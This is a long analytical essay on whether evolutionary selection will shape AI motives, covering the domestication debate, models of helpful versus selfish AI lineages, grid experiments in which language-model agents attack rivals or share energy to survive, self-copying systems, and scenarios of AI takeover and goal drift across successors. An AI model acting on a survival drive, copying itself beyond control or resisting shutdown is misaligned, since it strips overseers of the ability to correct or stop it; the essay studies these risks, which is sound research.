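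Whether competition rewards safety depends on who suffers when something goes wrong. Boudry and Friederich cite aviation, which became much safer in a competitive market, and note that the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to the bankruptcy of Pan Am. But passengers have a reason to avoid a dangerous airline, whereas someone who buys an AI system to outwit rivals may benefit from the traits that harm everyone else. Safety would therefore depend more on regulation. Boudry and Friederich grant that AI may be harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors, because it has many uses and its workings are opaque.

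### Breeders who may lose control

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning about "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Boudry and Friederich draw a similar distinction but are much more confident that breeders will stay in charge. Farmers selected cattle for milk and maize for larger cobs, and neither trait helped the organism escape, but developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which in the three researchers' view will erode control. They also argue that harm doesn't require superior intelligence. Their example, given in HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may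 soon emerge*, is the rabies virus, which has evolved to manipulate its mammalian hosts.

Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that greater ability does not by itself make a system want to escape, and cites the chess programs. He is right about that, but chess programs are able only at chess. Developers now select for general skill at planning and writing software, which would help a system escape if it ever had a reason to.

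The biologists also object that anyone can copy and modify a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Many people would then be selecting among versions of the model, and some will want virality or skill at attack. Boudry answers that having many breeders is normal. Thousands of people bred medieval crops and dogs for different purposes, and he thinks this variety makes it less likely that one selfish type will take over. His argument would fail if different purposes favoured the same trait. Spammers and armies want different things from an AI system, but both may want it to keep running when others try to stop it.

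Breeders can also misjudge what they have bred. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry point out in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that developers mostly test how a system behaves, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. Suppose a system fails disastrously once in 10,000 uses. A thousand independent tests would miss the fault about 90 percent of the time, and a million uses would produce about a hundred failures. Boudry responds that breeders worked this way for millennia without knowing any genetics, which is true, but a potato breeder's mistake poisoned only the people who ate the potatoes.

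It would also not be enough for AI systems to direct their own evolution. Boudry and Friederich argue that selection by a foresighted AI would be no more blind than selection by a human. But selection that isn't blind can still produce something nobody intended. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, model agents that generate variants of themselves and keep the best. If the agents judge the variants by the wrong standard, testing more of them leads to the wrong behaviour faster, while measured performance keeps improving.

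### When selection would favour helpful machines

Lo and Zhao ask when selection among AI systems would favour those that help people. In their model of human and AI populations, some copies of an AI system use part of their resources to help humans, while others use all of them to make more copies. Helping humans in general is not enough for the helpful type to spread, because a richer human population benefits every AI lineage, including those that did not help.

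But the copies in a lineage share the same weights and infrastructure, so one fault can disable them all. If people restore the helpful copies first, helping works as insurance. The simplest growth formula in Lo and Zhao's companion paper can illustrate this. Suppose that in nine generations out of ten only the selfish copies reproduce, and each leaves two. In the tenth a fault destroys them, and people restore only the helpful copies, which then leave two each. If each copy has a probability f of being helpful, the lineage grows over the ten generations by a factor of

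2¹⁰ × (1 − f)⁹ × f

An entirely selfish lineage dies out, and one that is half helpful ends no larger than it began. The lineage grows fastest when f is one tenth, which makes it about 40 times larger.

In this example, selection preserves some helpfulness, but nine copies in ten are selfish. In the full model too, selection may favour too little helpful behaviour for humans to survive. This helpfulness also disappears if people cannot tell which systems helped them, or if AI systems learn to restore themselves. People might also stop trying to identify helpful systems, since everyone benefits from well-behaved AI whether or not they helped to select it.

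These results come from a model, and nobody has measured the quantities it depends on, but they suggest what each side of the domestication debate would have to show. Hendrycks would need evidence that more self-serving AI systems won more users or computing power and left more successors over several generations, even though developers tried to remove the trait. Boudry and Friederich would need evidence that developers can recognise the trait, do not profit from it and will keep control of copying.

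The evidence is incomplete on both counts. Boudry points out that laboratories retrain models that misbehave and that newer models score better on tests of alignment, which measure how well a system does what its developers intend. Domestication predicts this, but the scores come from behavioural tests, which can miss rare failures. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit instruction, or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that this ability did not evolve, but it would let systems reproduce outside human control. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add that regulators need a measurable point at which a system counts as able to evolve. Without one, each side can classify the same system in its own favour.

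### Motives learned from human writing

A language model learns by predicting text, most of which people wrote. People's evolved motives affect what they write about hunger, rivalry, revenge and status, so a model trained on that text may reproduce the behavior that goes with those motives. In that case, Zador and LeCun could be right that AI never evolved a survival instinct but wrong about how it will act.

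Boudry uses the same fact to reassure people. He thinks a model that appears to scheme is continuing a story, much as it would profess love if someone cast it in a romance. In his view, it has no interests to advance, because the scheme's success would not affect its future copies. An imitation of ambition could still do damage if the model controlled real money or weapons, though it would probably be less persistent than the real drive, since a change in the story might end it.

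People also write about sharing, fairness and overthrowing tyrants, so a model trained on human text can learn both the wish to dominate and the resentment of domination that Boehm described. Developers then train the model further to be helpful, which strengthens some of these patterns and weakens others. We therefore can't make a definite forecast from imitation without information about the particular model and its situation.

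### Agents competing for energy

Several recent experiments have placed language models in environments where resources are scarce. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed agents on a 30-by-30 grid with scattered energy sources. Agents used 2 units of energy to move, 1 to stay still and 150 to reproduce, and gained 50 from each source. They could send messages, share energy, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. Masumori and Ikegami gave the agents no goal in the prompt, but did tell them that they would die if they ran out of energy and that they could "attack and kill" others.

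In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no energy source anywhere. The researchers tested eight models, then repeated the test with one added sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game. The table gives the percentage of trials with an attack or with sharing.

| Model | Attacks, standard prompt | Attacks, "game" prompt | Sharing, standard prompt | Sharing, "game" prompt |
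|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 83 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Five of the eight models never attacked. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 were just as peaceful as their smaller companion models. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per setting. If so, GPT-4o's attacks fell from five trials to one, and a gap at least that large would turn up about 8 percent of the time even if the added sentence made no difference.

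Another test sent agents north to collect treasure. When the route was safe, seven of the eight models complied every time. When it crossed lethal poison, compliance fell to 33 percent for GPT-4o and three other models, but stayed at 100 percent for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A single survival instinct cannot easily explain both tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro always walked into the poison, although it had killed for energy in half its trials in the other test, and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually refused to cross, even though it usually gave energy away when starving.

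Other experiments confirm that the set-up matters a lot. Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, put 16 agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet into a similar world. When food was easy to get, they made 76 attacks in one 60-turn game and 85 in another. In a game where they competed to reproduce, they made none in 40 turns. Pasichnyk concludes that reproductive competition eliminates aggression, but the reproductive version also had a smaller grid and new actions, and he ran it only once. It is therefore too early to attribute the difference to the type of competition.

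In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, 2026), five small open models used energy for every word they generated, earned it by answering exam questions, and shut down when it ran out. Only a gift from another agent could revive them. When the prompt told each agent to maximise its own energy, none gave any away in the main experiment. When it told them to maximise the group's total, one agent spent 29 percent of its actions on gifts, and some agents gave away so much that they shut down. In a version that let agents sabotage jobs, only one did so, four times, under the selfish instruction. This is weak evidence that the agents were good-natured, because sabotage used energy and gained the saboteur nothing, and the instruction was to maximise energy, not to finish ahead of the others.

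*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) found that language-model agents tended to cooperate in repeated games where both sides could gain, though the result depended on the prompt and the model. The models in all these experiments are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so their rates of attack and sharing are a poor guide to current systems.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

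GPT-4o's attacks fit all three explanations. An agent with goals it could pursue later has a reason to stay alive. Human writing often depicts desperate people killing for the last food, and the prompt described such a situation. Developers may also have favoured versions that persist when resources run low, because those versions finish more tasks. Claude 3.5 Haiku's generosity could likewise come from either human stories about sharing or developers selecting for helpfulness.

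Masumori and Ikegami take the effect of the "game" sentence on GPT-4o as a sign of a real survival instinct, because an agent that was only playing to win should attack in a game too. They also suggest that models absorb such behaviour from human text, and imitation would explain the change just as well, since people write differently about games and about starvation. An agent could also refuse to cross the poison without having a survival instinct. Agents that obeyed got about half as far north as agents on the safe route, so many probably died before they reached the treasure, and an agent that cared only about the treasure would have had a good reason to stay out.

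Researchers could test for instrumental reasoning by varying whether an agent must survive for its task to be completed. If it knows that another agent will finish the task equally well, it has no instrumental reason to kill in order to live. To test for imitation, they could keep the incentives the same but describe them in accounting terms, without mentioning death or hunger. Masumori and Ikegami replaced "attack and kill" with "attack and eliminate" or just "attack" and saw similar behaviour, but the scenario was still a fight for survival.

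A test of selection would need agents with heritable differences in disposition. In Masumori and Ikegami's world, parents and offspring ran on the same model, so selection had no such differences to act on. Pasichnyk's offspring inherited attributes such as strength and speed, but the same model made all their decisions, and only three were born. Researchers would have to start with agents of varied dispositions, copy the ones that lasted longest, and see whether later generations attacked more often. To test Boudry and Friederich's claim directly, they could then repeat the experiment with a human choosing which agents to copy.

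The cause of a motive matters to a forecaster because it affects which attempts at prevention would work. Changing the training text might remove a motive that agents learned by imitation, but it would do little about an instrumental reason to seek power, which would grow stronger as agents took on longer tasks. If selection favored the motive, it could return after developers had trained it away.

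## Working out what continued selection would favour

If selection can bring back traits that developers have trained away, anyone making a long-range forecast has to work out which ones it would bring back. Nobody has seen the conditions in which future agents will compete, so the forecast can rely only on features that almost any competition would share.

### A direct wish for descendants

Hanson gives the most general forecast in *On Evolved Values*. Evolved creatures already act roughly as if they valued having many descendants, at least in the environment that shaped them, but humans do so through many separate desires. Hanson predicts that with enough further selection, our descendants will want more descendants directly, know that they want this, and work out how to achieve it.

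His reason is that someone with an abstract aim can adapt better to change. A liking for sex stopped reliably leading to children once contraception arrived, but someone who wanted children would have adjusted. The more varied the environments our descendants live in, the more selection should favour this flexibility.

The prediction covers artificial as well as biological descendants, and it applies even when rules limit competition. Selection favours those who please the mob if a mob punishes anyone who breaks its norms, and those who gain influence over a world government if that government decides who may reproduce. Hanson expects agents to do these things in order to have more descendants. He thinks the same would hold if whole communities or work teams reproduced as units.

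Spreading one part of your way of life is not enough to make it last. Hanson imagines someone whose actions make the colour purple more common. If the other habits that lead this person to promote purple reproduce less than their rivals, purple will eventually decline too. Likewise, if someone builds a useful bridge at the expense of their own lineage, fewer people in the future will be inclined to build bridges.

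Hanson qualifies the forecast by noting that agents might not give all future descendants equal weight. There may also be many equilibria, and in some, maximising reproduction might also serve other things we value, though he doubts that the conditions for such an equilibrium would last. A strong government of the whole civilisation could also stop selection, but he thinks the drawbacks would be too great.

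The prediction is weakest where it moves from behaviour to motive. An agent that strongly wants descendants but plans poorly will lose to one that wants them moderately and plans well, so selection might improve planning long before it strengthens that desire. An agent also need not want descendants if someone else decides how many copies to make, as developers now do with AI systems, because it could spread by being useful.

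The prediction is about how many agents will have a given drive, not how much power those agents will have. States, for example, have grown by taking territory rather than by producing more states. A future world might contain a great many small agents that want copies of themselves and a few large ones that want land or energy, and the few could control most of the resources.

### Saving and patience

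Economists have worked out in more detail how selection could determine the weight people give to the future. *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (Hansson and Stuart 1990) models lineages in an environment that can support only a limited population. A lineage that saves too little leaves its descendants poor, while one that saves too much maintains its capital with resources it could have used to raise children. In equilibrium, the population is as large as the environment can sustain, and the surviving lineages act as if they gave each future generation's welfare the same weight as their own.

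The amount of work and saving that selection favours varies with the environment. According to the blog post *Natural selection and saving*, Hansson and Stuart suggest that this could explain why people first escaped from Malthusian poverty in regions with harsh winters. One difficulty, according to the post, is that Malthusian models usually link high productivity to dense populations, whereas these thrifty people lived in thinly populated places. The explanation would require their preferences to have formed when the first settlers arrived and hardly changed as the population grew.

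In 1994 Rogers, in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, took account of sexual reproduction. Suppose a mother can give up some food now so that her daughter will have more on reaching the age her mother is today. At that age the daughter will have the same reproductive prospects as her mother has now, but she shares only half of her mother's genes. The food must therefore double over a generation for the sacrifice to be worth making. In a population of constant size, this gives

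annual interest rate = ln 2 / years in a generation

or 2.3 percent for a generation of 30 years and 2.0 percent for one of 35. Rogers's own estimate is about 2 percent. Hanson thought that a doubling per generation fitted historic interest rates. If the population is growing, a gene copied later makes up a smaller share of the total, so the growth rate is added to the discount rate.

Robson and Szentes (2008), in a comment also titled *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, accept the approach but reject the prediction. A 20-year-old mother may save for when her newborn daughter is 20, and a 30-year-old mother for when hers is 30. Savings double in 20 years at an interest rate of 3.5 percent and in 30 years at 2.3 percent, and a single market rate cannot equal both. Rogers also treats all children as alike, although those who inherit more are more likely to survive. In Robson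 and Szentes's own example, the saving that selection favours depends in a complex way on how consumption affects survival at different ages.

The models also fit people's behaviour badly. They often imply a discount rate of a couple of percent a year, but *Impatience and aggregate risk* notes that studies of actual choices find 10 percent or more. Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson explain part of the gap by risks to survival that strike everybody at once, which can make selection favour greater impatience. The models disagree about how discounting changes with age, too. Hansson and Stuart found that young men should discount the future more heavily than children or men over 35. *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers* concludes nearly the opposite, that the discount rate probably falls until the middle of life and then rises.

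For a forecaster, the most useful result of this research concerns asexual reproduction. An exact copy has all of its original's heritable traits, so the factor of one half that comes with sexual reproduction disappears. In a population of constant size, that removes the reason to discount a copy's future. Blume and Easley's model of investors who reproduce asexually supports a similar conclusion. As Hanson summarises it, selection favours the greatest possible patience, the beliefs closest to the truth, and a level of caution at which each doubling of wealth is equally valuable. His 1997 forecast of more patient and cautious descendants drew on this reasoning. The exact discount rate for humans is in dispute, but the predicted shift towards patience doesn't depend on it.

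### Minds that outsource themselves, and endless work

Selection could favour qualities that seem like improvements on human nature, such as patience and accuracy, and still remove nearly everything we care about. Bostrom describes two ways this could happen, both involving uploads, which are software copies of human minds.

In the first scenario, people learn to isolate parts of an uploaded mind and connect them to parts of others. An upload might decide it doesn't need to know arithmetic because it can rent a specialist module. It might then rent its language skills, and finally hire an executive module to examine its goals and manage its affairs. Uploads that insist on doing everything themselves may enjoy it, but they are less efficient and are outcompeted. The process could end in a rich and technologically advanced society with no conscious beings.

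In the second, minds remain conscious but have no time for anything except work. Humans evolved a taste for jokes, friendship and dancing because these once raised fitness. In a later economy, the fittest life might be repetitive labour to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Uploads could make the selection pressure severe, since they can copy themselves almost instantly and a copy needs no childhood. Their population might double within days. No economy grows that fast, so incomes would fall toward subsistence unless someone restricted copying.

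A peacock's tail is wasteful, but it reliably shows that its owner is healthy, and some human art and humour may have a similar function. Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that play would survive as a display of this kind. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, which uploads don't need. Instead of displaying its abilities, an upload could hire an auditor to inspect its mind and certify them, much as lenders rely on bank statements more than on expensive watches. And some displays have no value in themselves, such as the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, in which rival chiefs publicly destroyed their wealth.

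Bostrom offers no evidence that either future is likely. Modules might work well together only if each were tailored to the others, in which case something like a whole human mind could remain the most efficient unit. He argues only that we have no good reason to be confident of this.

He also separates two meanings of "outcompeted". The uploads that still enjoy themselves might lose their resources and die out, or they might survive without declining in number while their share of the world's wealth shrinks toward nothing. The second outcome might be pleasant for them, but they would have less and less influence over what happened next.

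### Burning the cosmic commons

Hanson (1998) argues in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* that colonising space could make this pressure worse, even though the amount of room there seems to offer an escape. In his model, colonists send out small vessels called seeds, which land at oases such as stars, grow there, and launch more seeds. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so the first to arrive takes it. Colonists have varied or changeable values, and each colony acts independently. If the wave of colonisation travels far enough, the colonists at its front will be those whose behaviour keeps them there, whatever the founders wanted.

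At the leading edge, a colony may launch an enormous number of seeds, but on average only one survives to found another colony. If more survived, some colonists could advance faster by leaving sooner or flying farther, even though fewer of their seeds would survive. They would pull ahead and become the new leading edge, and this would continue until no surplus remained.

Tough seeds become very valuable. Suppose dust and radiation destroy all but one in a trillion seeds on each crossing. Halving the death rate per unit of distance raises the odds of survival to one in a million. A colony would then do as well with a million tougher seeds as with a trillion ordinary ones, so it would be willing to spend up to a million times as many resources on each.

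Colonists in this model are infinitely patient about any investment whose returns keep up with the wave. Those who fall behind but keep their ancestors' preferences hurry to catch up rather than settle down and build lasting civilisations. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

Vallstrom (2024), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, doubts that advanced societies would want to colonise whole galaxies, since extra resources bring them less and less benefit. That may be true of most societies, but one lineage with other tastes would be enough to start Hanson's wave. Vallstrom also notes that colonists take up room, so they cannot multiply exponentially for long. This is a reason not to extend early growth rates into the distant future, but it agrees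 with Hanson's finding that each colony at the edge has one successor on average.

The assumptions about independence and property are easier to question. Hanson acknowledges that he has not modelled enforceable claims, coordination among colonies, or slower colonists with different preferences, who might use what the first wave left behind. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he argues that the result depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

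### How long a takeover takes

All these forecasts rely on small differences in growth adding up, and we can calculate how quickly they do so. Suppose that one type makes up 1 percent of the total, measured in numbers or in wealth, and grows one percentage point a year faster than the rest. The ratio of its share to everyone else's starts at 1 to 99 and rises by a factor of e^(0.01t) after t years. The two shares are equal when this factor reaches 99, so

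t = ln 99 / 0.01 ≈ 460 years

The type reaches 99 percent after another 460 years. Only the difference between the growth rates matters, so the result is the same whether the whole economy is growing or shrinking.

| Growth advantage, in percentage points a year | Years from 1 percent to half | Years from 1 percent to 99 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 230 | 460 |
| 1 | 460 | 920 |
| 0.1 | 4,600 | 9,200 |
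| 0.01 | 46,000 | 92,000 |

Differences in patience could produce the larger advantages. In a standard model, an investor who values each doubling of wealth equally spends a fraction of it each year equal to their discount rate. If both earned the same return, the wealth of someone who discounts at 2 percent, as Rogers's mothers do, would grow two percentage points a year more slowly than that of a perfectly patient investor. The patient type's share of all wealth would rise from 1 percent to half in 230 years, or in 46 years if everyone else discounted at 10 percent.

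The calculation assumes that the type's advantage stays the same as it becomes common. In the Hawk-Dove game, the Hawks' advantage disappears as they spread. An advantage can also disappear in nature when rivals evolve ways to counter the winning type.

### Gathering first and spending later

The advantage might also be much smaller than it looks. *The Future of Darwinism* (Tomasik, 2013) discusses an argument by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, which Carl Shulman had made earlier about colonising space. Imagine one agent that wants to fill the universe with happy people and another that wants to fill it with copies of itself. The first will do better to gather resources as fast as the second, or to join others in stopping it, and use them to make people happy later. Two agents that follow the same strategy grow at the same rate, so neither takes over.

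Christiano concludes that "What natural selection selects for is patience", not selfishness. He argues that selfish creatures have won so often because animals and people mostly pursue short-term goals. Those who want to help others tend to help them now, while those who want power spend their time getting it. Agents that plan far enough ahead would all seek power first, whatever they wanted it for.

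An unselfish goal could put a self-copying space probe at only a tiny disadvantage. The probe must carry a huge store of information about navigation and engineering, and an instruction to create happy people at the end of the journey would add very little. Suppose the extra load slows the probe by one part in a trillion. After a race of ten billion light-years it would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, far less than the differences caused by accidents and by the uneven spacing of stars. This gap would eventually decide an endless race, but the race has a limit because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach. Once no empty systems remain, probes would gain nothing by burning the last ones as fuel to travel faster.

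This is a strong objection to the claim that competition must destroy every value except growth. It works best in Hanson's cosmic race, where the winners can eventually stop competing. If rivals can still attack, an agent that starts spending resources on happiness has less left for defence, and may have to keep postponing that spending. It is much less clear that competitors who share the Earth could ever safely spend this way.

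### The cost of keeping a goal

The reply also assumes that whichever agent eventually spends the resources will still have the first agent's goals. Over millions of years, an agent would have to replace itself with many improved versions. Preserving its goals through those replacements could require far more than a few extra instructions in a probe.

Suppose that two AI systems each earn a 5 percent return a year and reinvest it in better successors. One wants its successors to share its values and spends a fiftieth of its return on checking them. The other is content with any capable successor, so it skips the checks. The careful system grows at 4.9 percent a year and the careless one at 5. The careless system would need 4,600 years to go from 1 percent of the total to half, by the earlier formula. If checking took a fifth of the careful system's return, the careless system would need 460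 years.

Caution can have drawbacks other than expense. An agent that fears its copies will turn against it may refuse to make many. A religious community that forbids outside learning protects its faith but gives up knowledge that would make it more powerful. Some colonies that broke away from their parent countries became so influential that they spread the parent country's language and customs further than loyal colonies might have.

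A careless system also risks producing successors that are careful, or that want something unrelated to growth, in which case its own disposition will not spread. Selection should therefore favour some intermediate degree of care, which probably depends on how much is still unclaimed. An agent can gain a lot by moving fast when there is new territory or a new kind of technology to exploit, and unfamiliar designs are hard to check. It gains less by rushing once others have taken everything.

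Better technology could make checking easier. Bostrom suggests safety pacts, in which an agent gives someone it trusts, possibly a copy of itself, the power to reverse a change it would not have approved beforehand. This could work well for small improvements. After a large one, the overseer would have to judge a mind more capable than its own, and if it upgraded itself to keep up, it would need an overseer too. Error-correcting codes would not help, because they catch accidental changes and cannot show whether a deliberate redesign has preserved the original goal.

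The disagreement is about how the effort needed to preserve a goal changes as agents become more capable. If it falls toward zero, Christiano's reply succeeds and the values that agents start with could last. If each new design is as hard to check as the previous one, competition will go on changing what agents want. Nobody has measured this effort for agents that can redesign themselves.

Tomasik accepts that far-sighted altruists could survive but expects them to remain a minority, because companies and governments also plan ahead. He doubts that caring about events a million years away gives much advantage over rivals who plan strategically over shorter periods. The growth formula supports this. Someone who reinvests 99 percent of a 5 percent return grows only 0.05 percentage points a year more slowly than someone who reinvests all of it, so the more patient type would need about 9,200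 years to go from a 1 percent share to half. Selfish people might also become more patient if they expected to live for billions of years.

Tomasik adds that values can change a great deal without selection. Reproductive rules have mattered in a few cases, such as the Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade having children. But most recent changes in what people value have had little to do with who left more descendants. He therefore puts limited trust in any theoretical argument for a dramatic shift. As a starting point, he expects the balance between egoists and altruists to resemble that among powerful people today, though their particular values will differ.

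### Cooperation under competition

A more hopeful argument doesn't depend on old values surviving. On an account like Alexander's, competition produced human kindness, friendship and anger at cheats. If AI systems compete for long enough, they might develop something similar for the same reasons. They could even cooperate better than we do, since they might inspect one another's code and remember every betrayal.

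For selection to favour cooperation, agents must gain more by working together than apart. They also need to meet repeatedly, recognise those who have cheated before, and communicate well enough to make agreements. Above all, their power must be roughly equal.

A simple game shows why. Two agents meet again and again, and each earns 3 per meeting while both cooperate. An agent that cheats earns 5 once. After that the victim stops cooperating, and the cheat earns only P per meeting. If d is the probability that they will meet again each time, cheating does not pay as long as

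d ≥ 2 / (5 − P)

Between equals, P might be 1, and cooperation holds if d, the chance of another meeting, is at least 0.5. A stronger agent can take some of what it wants by force even after the victim resists. If that gives it 2.5 per meeting, d must be at least 0.8. If it gives 3 or more, the prospect of future meetings won't keep the stronger agent cooperating, however likely those meetings are.

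An agent stronger than any single rival still has reason to cooperate if the others can combine against it, as Boehm's foragers did against would-be masters. It would lose that reason if it were stronger than all of them together. The argument therefore gives some reassurance about a multipolar future but almost none about a singleton that one agent creates by force.

Even where cooperation is advantageous, it may look different from human morality. People follow rules such as "do not steal" partly because they cannot calculate the consequences of every theft. Agents that could calculate them might cooperate only while they expected to benefit. Perfect monitoring would make betrayal rare, but it would remove the need for loyalty and for anger at cheats. Agents that mainly dealt with copies of themselves could become selfless toward those copies and remain selfish toward everyone else, since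 in Alger and Weibull's model the degree of morality depends on how often an agent meets its own type.

Humans might not be included either. Tomasik expects powerful agents to keep trading favours, but is unsure whether compassion for the powerless will survive. In the game above, a human who could neither help nor harm the other player would give that player no reason to cooperate.

### Heritable variation, cost and fidelity

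A forecaster using the forward-looking argument has to estimate three things. The first is heritable variation, meaning whether some agents have the trait and pass it on. The trait's initial share matters little. With a one-percentage-point advantage in annual growth, a type that starts at one in a million reches half in about 1,400 years, only three times as long as one that starts at 1 percent. But if every agent is a faithful copy of the same original, there are no differences for selection to act on.

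The second is how much growth an agent gives up by holding a value. The takeover time is inversely proportional to this loss, so a hundredfold error in estimating the loss produces a hundredfold error in the predicted time. The loss can't be inferred from how much the agent cares about something. An agent might care intensely about happiness in the distant future and give up no growth for it now, or care only mildly about leisure and take every afternoon off.

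The third is the fidelity of copying, which includes changes of mind during an agent's life as well as errors at its birth. Suppose that a fast-growing type has an advantage of s a year, but a fraction m of its members turn into the slower type each year and none return. Its share then settles at

1 − m / s

With an advantage of one percentage point and a conversion rate of 0.4 percent a year, the fast type's share levels off at 60 percent, so it never takes over completely. If 1 percent or more convert each year, its share falls toward zero. The same formula applies to agents that try to keep a goal that puts them at a competitive disadvantage, except that both selection and conversion then reduce their share.

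All three estimates depend on how fast agents reproduce. Among humans, selection would take centuries even with a growth advantage of one percentage point a year, which would be large. Uploads that doubled in a few days could have an advantage of one point a day, and the type that starts at 1 percent of the population would then reach half in 460 days.

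## Reading the biological and historical record for a trend toward one power

A type of agent can take over a population without any single agent taking over the world. Even if every surviving upload were perfectly patient, there could be billions of them competing with each other. Some forecasters predict how many independent powers there will be by looking at how that number has changed in the past.

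The historical trend behind Bostrom's forecast of a singleton runs from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms, city-states and nation states to regional alliances. He cites *Nonzero* (1999), in which the journalist Robert Wright argues that new forms of mutually beneficial cooperation keep emerging among both genes and people. Assadi starts the sequence earlier, when the most complex organisms were single cells. Simple bodies such as sponges followed, then bodies with specialised organs, then social animals such as ants and wolves. Human bands gave way to farming towns, then to Rome and ancient China, and then to a world economy with one or a few superpowers. A world government would be the next and highest level.

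Assadi also points out that no state has ever ruled the whole world, and no organism has contained all of life, except perhaps at the very beginning. The largest units have grown, but there have always been several of them. To decide which of these patterns will continue, we need to know why the units grew and whether that cause would still operate when only a few were left.

### How parts became wholes

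The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry gave the standard account of the biological half of the sequence in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995). In many of the transitions they describe, things that could once reproduce on their own could later reproduce only as parts of something larger. Genes joined into chromosomes. Free-living bacteria became the mitochondria that supply our cells with energy. Single cells formed animals and plants, and some insects formed colonies with sterile workers.

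In each merger, a part that reproduced at the expense of the others could do well for a while, even if it destroyed the whole, as a cancer cell does. Larger units lasted only where something kept such parts in check.

| Part | How it can cheat | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| Gene | Gets into more than its share of eggs or sperm | The usual process of cell division gives both versions of a gene an equal chance |
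| Mitochondrion | Multiplies faster than its rivals and harms the cell | Most species inherit mitochondria from one parent, so those in a body are nearly identical |
| Body cell | Divides without limit | All the cells descend from one fertilised egg, and most cannot found a new body |
| Honeybee worker | Lays her own eggs | Other workers eat them |

A world power could copy the bees by rewarding countries that cooperated and punishing those that did not. The other safeguards would be much harder to reproduce. Countries are not near-identical copies with a common interest in one another's success. Unlike a liver, they also keep the ability to live on their own. The fifteen republics of the Soviet Union had their own governments and borders, and in 1991 they became fifteen states.

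Stewart (2019), in *The Trajectory of Evolution and Its Implications for Humanity*, thinks policing is enough. He calls it management, meaning any process with the power to reward cooperators and suppress free riders, and he finds it in early cells, insect colonies, companies and governments. Since there are always gains to be had from cooperating on a larger scale, he expects integration to continue to the whole planet and eventually to galaxies. But he concedes that the last step on Earth would be different. Competition between bodies, or between colonies, rewarded those whose parts worked together best. There will never be a population of global organisations competing on one planet, so Stewart concludes that humanity will have to build a global organisation deliberately. That turns his forecast into something closer to a recommendation. (Two remaining blocs could still fight until one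 of them won. The winner would then have no rival to punish it for falling apart.)

The biologist Stephen Jay Gould doubted that selection had pushed life toward complexity. Life began about as simple as it could be, so even aimless change would occasionally produce something more complex, and the maximum complexity would rise over time. One way to test whether selection favors complexity is to check whether the small units have survived. Bacteria are still everywhere after billions of years. Stewart replies that some bacteria did join larger cells, that others live in gaps between soil particles where nothing larger would fit, and that humans are managing more and more of the rest. Only the last of these replies suggests that the small units are disappearing.

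Almost all the villages that once governed themselves now belong to states, so the political trend looks much more like the result of steady pressure than the biological one does. The political trend must be judged on its own evidence, because adding cells and ant colonies to the start of the sequence doesn't make the next step more probable.

### Competition without a single survivor

The ecological principle of competitive exclusion seems to favour one winner. If two species depend on the same scarce resource in the same place, and conditions stay constant, the one that uses it slightly better will eventually eliminate the other. The Russian biologist Georgy Gause demonstrated this in the 1930s with two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond creature. Each thrived when he grew it alone, but when he put them together on the same food, one died out. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro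 applied the principle to politics in 1978, treating the growth of states as competitive exclusion among societies that needed the same land.

The principle requires the better competitor to keep its advantage as it spreads. Under frequency-dependent selection, as in the Hawk-Dove game, it may not. Suppose that a type making up a share f of the population has a growth advantage, in percentage points a year, of

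1 − f / 0.6

While the type is very rare, it grows one point faster than the rest. At a share of 30 percent the advantage has halved, and at 60 percent it is gone. Above that, the type grows more slowly than its rivals, so its share falls back to 60 percent. With a constant advantage, it would have taken over almost completely. The practical test for coexistence is whether each competitor grows faster than the others when rare.

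The longest-running experiment on bacterial evolution shows that competition need not leave a single survivor. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from the same strain, in flasks where the main food was a little glucose. Every day his team moved one hundredth of each culture to a fresh flask. The flasks had no predators and no refuges, so if competition ever leaves a single survivor, it should have done so here. *The Dynamics of Molecular Evolution over 60,000 Generations* (Good et al., 2017) reports DNA sequences from samples taken every 500 generations. In most of the populations, at least two lineages had coexisted for thousands of generations while each continued to evolve.

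In the best-studied population, one lineage grows faster on glucose and releases by-products such as acetate, which the other lineage is better at using. When the glucose specialist is common, it produces enough acetate for the other lineage to increase its share of the population.

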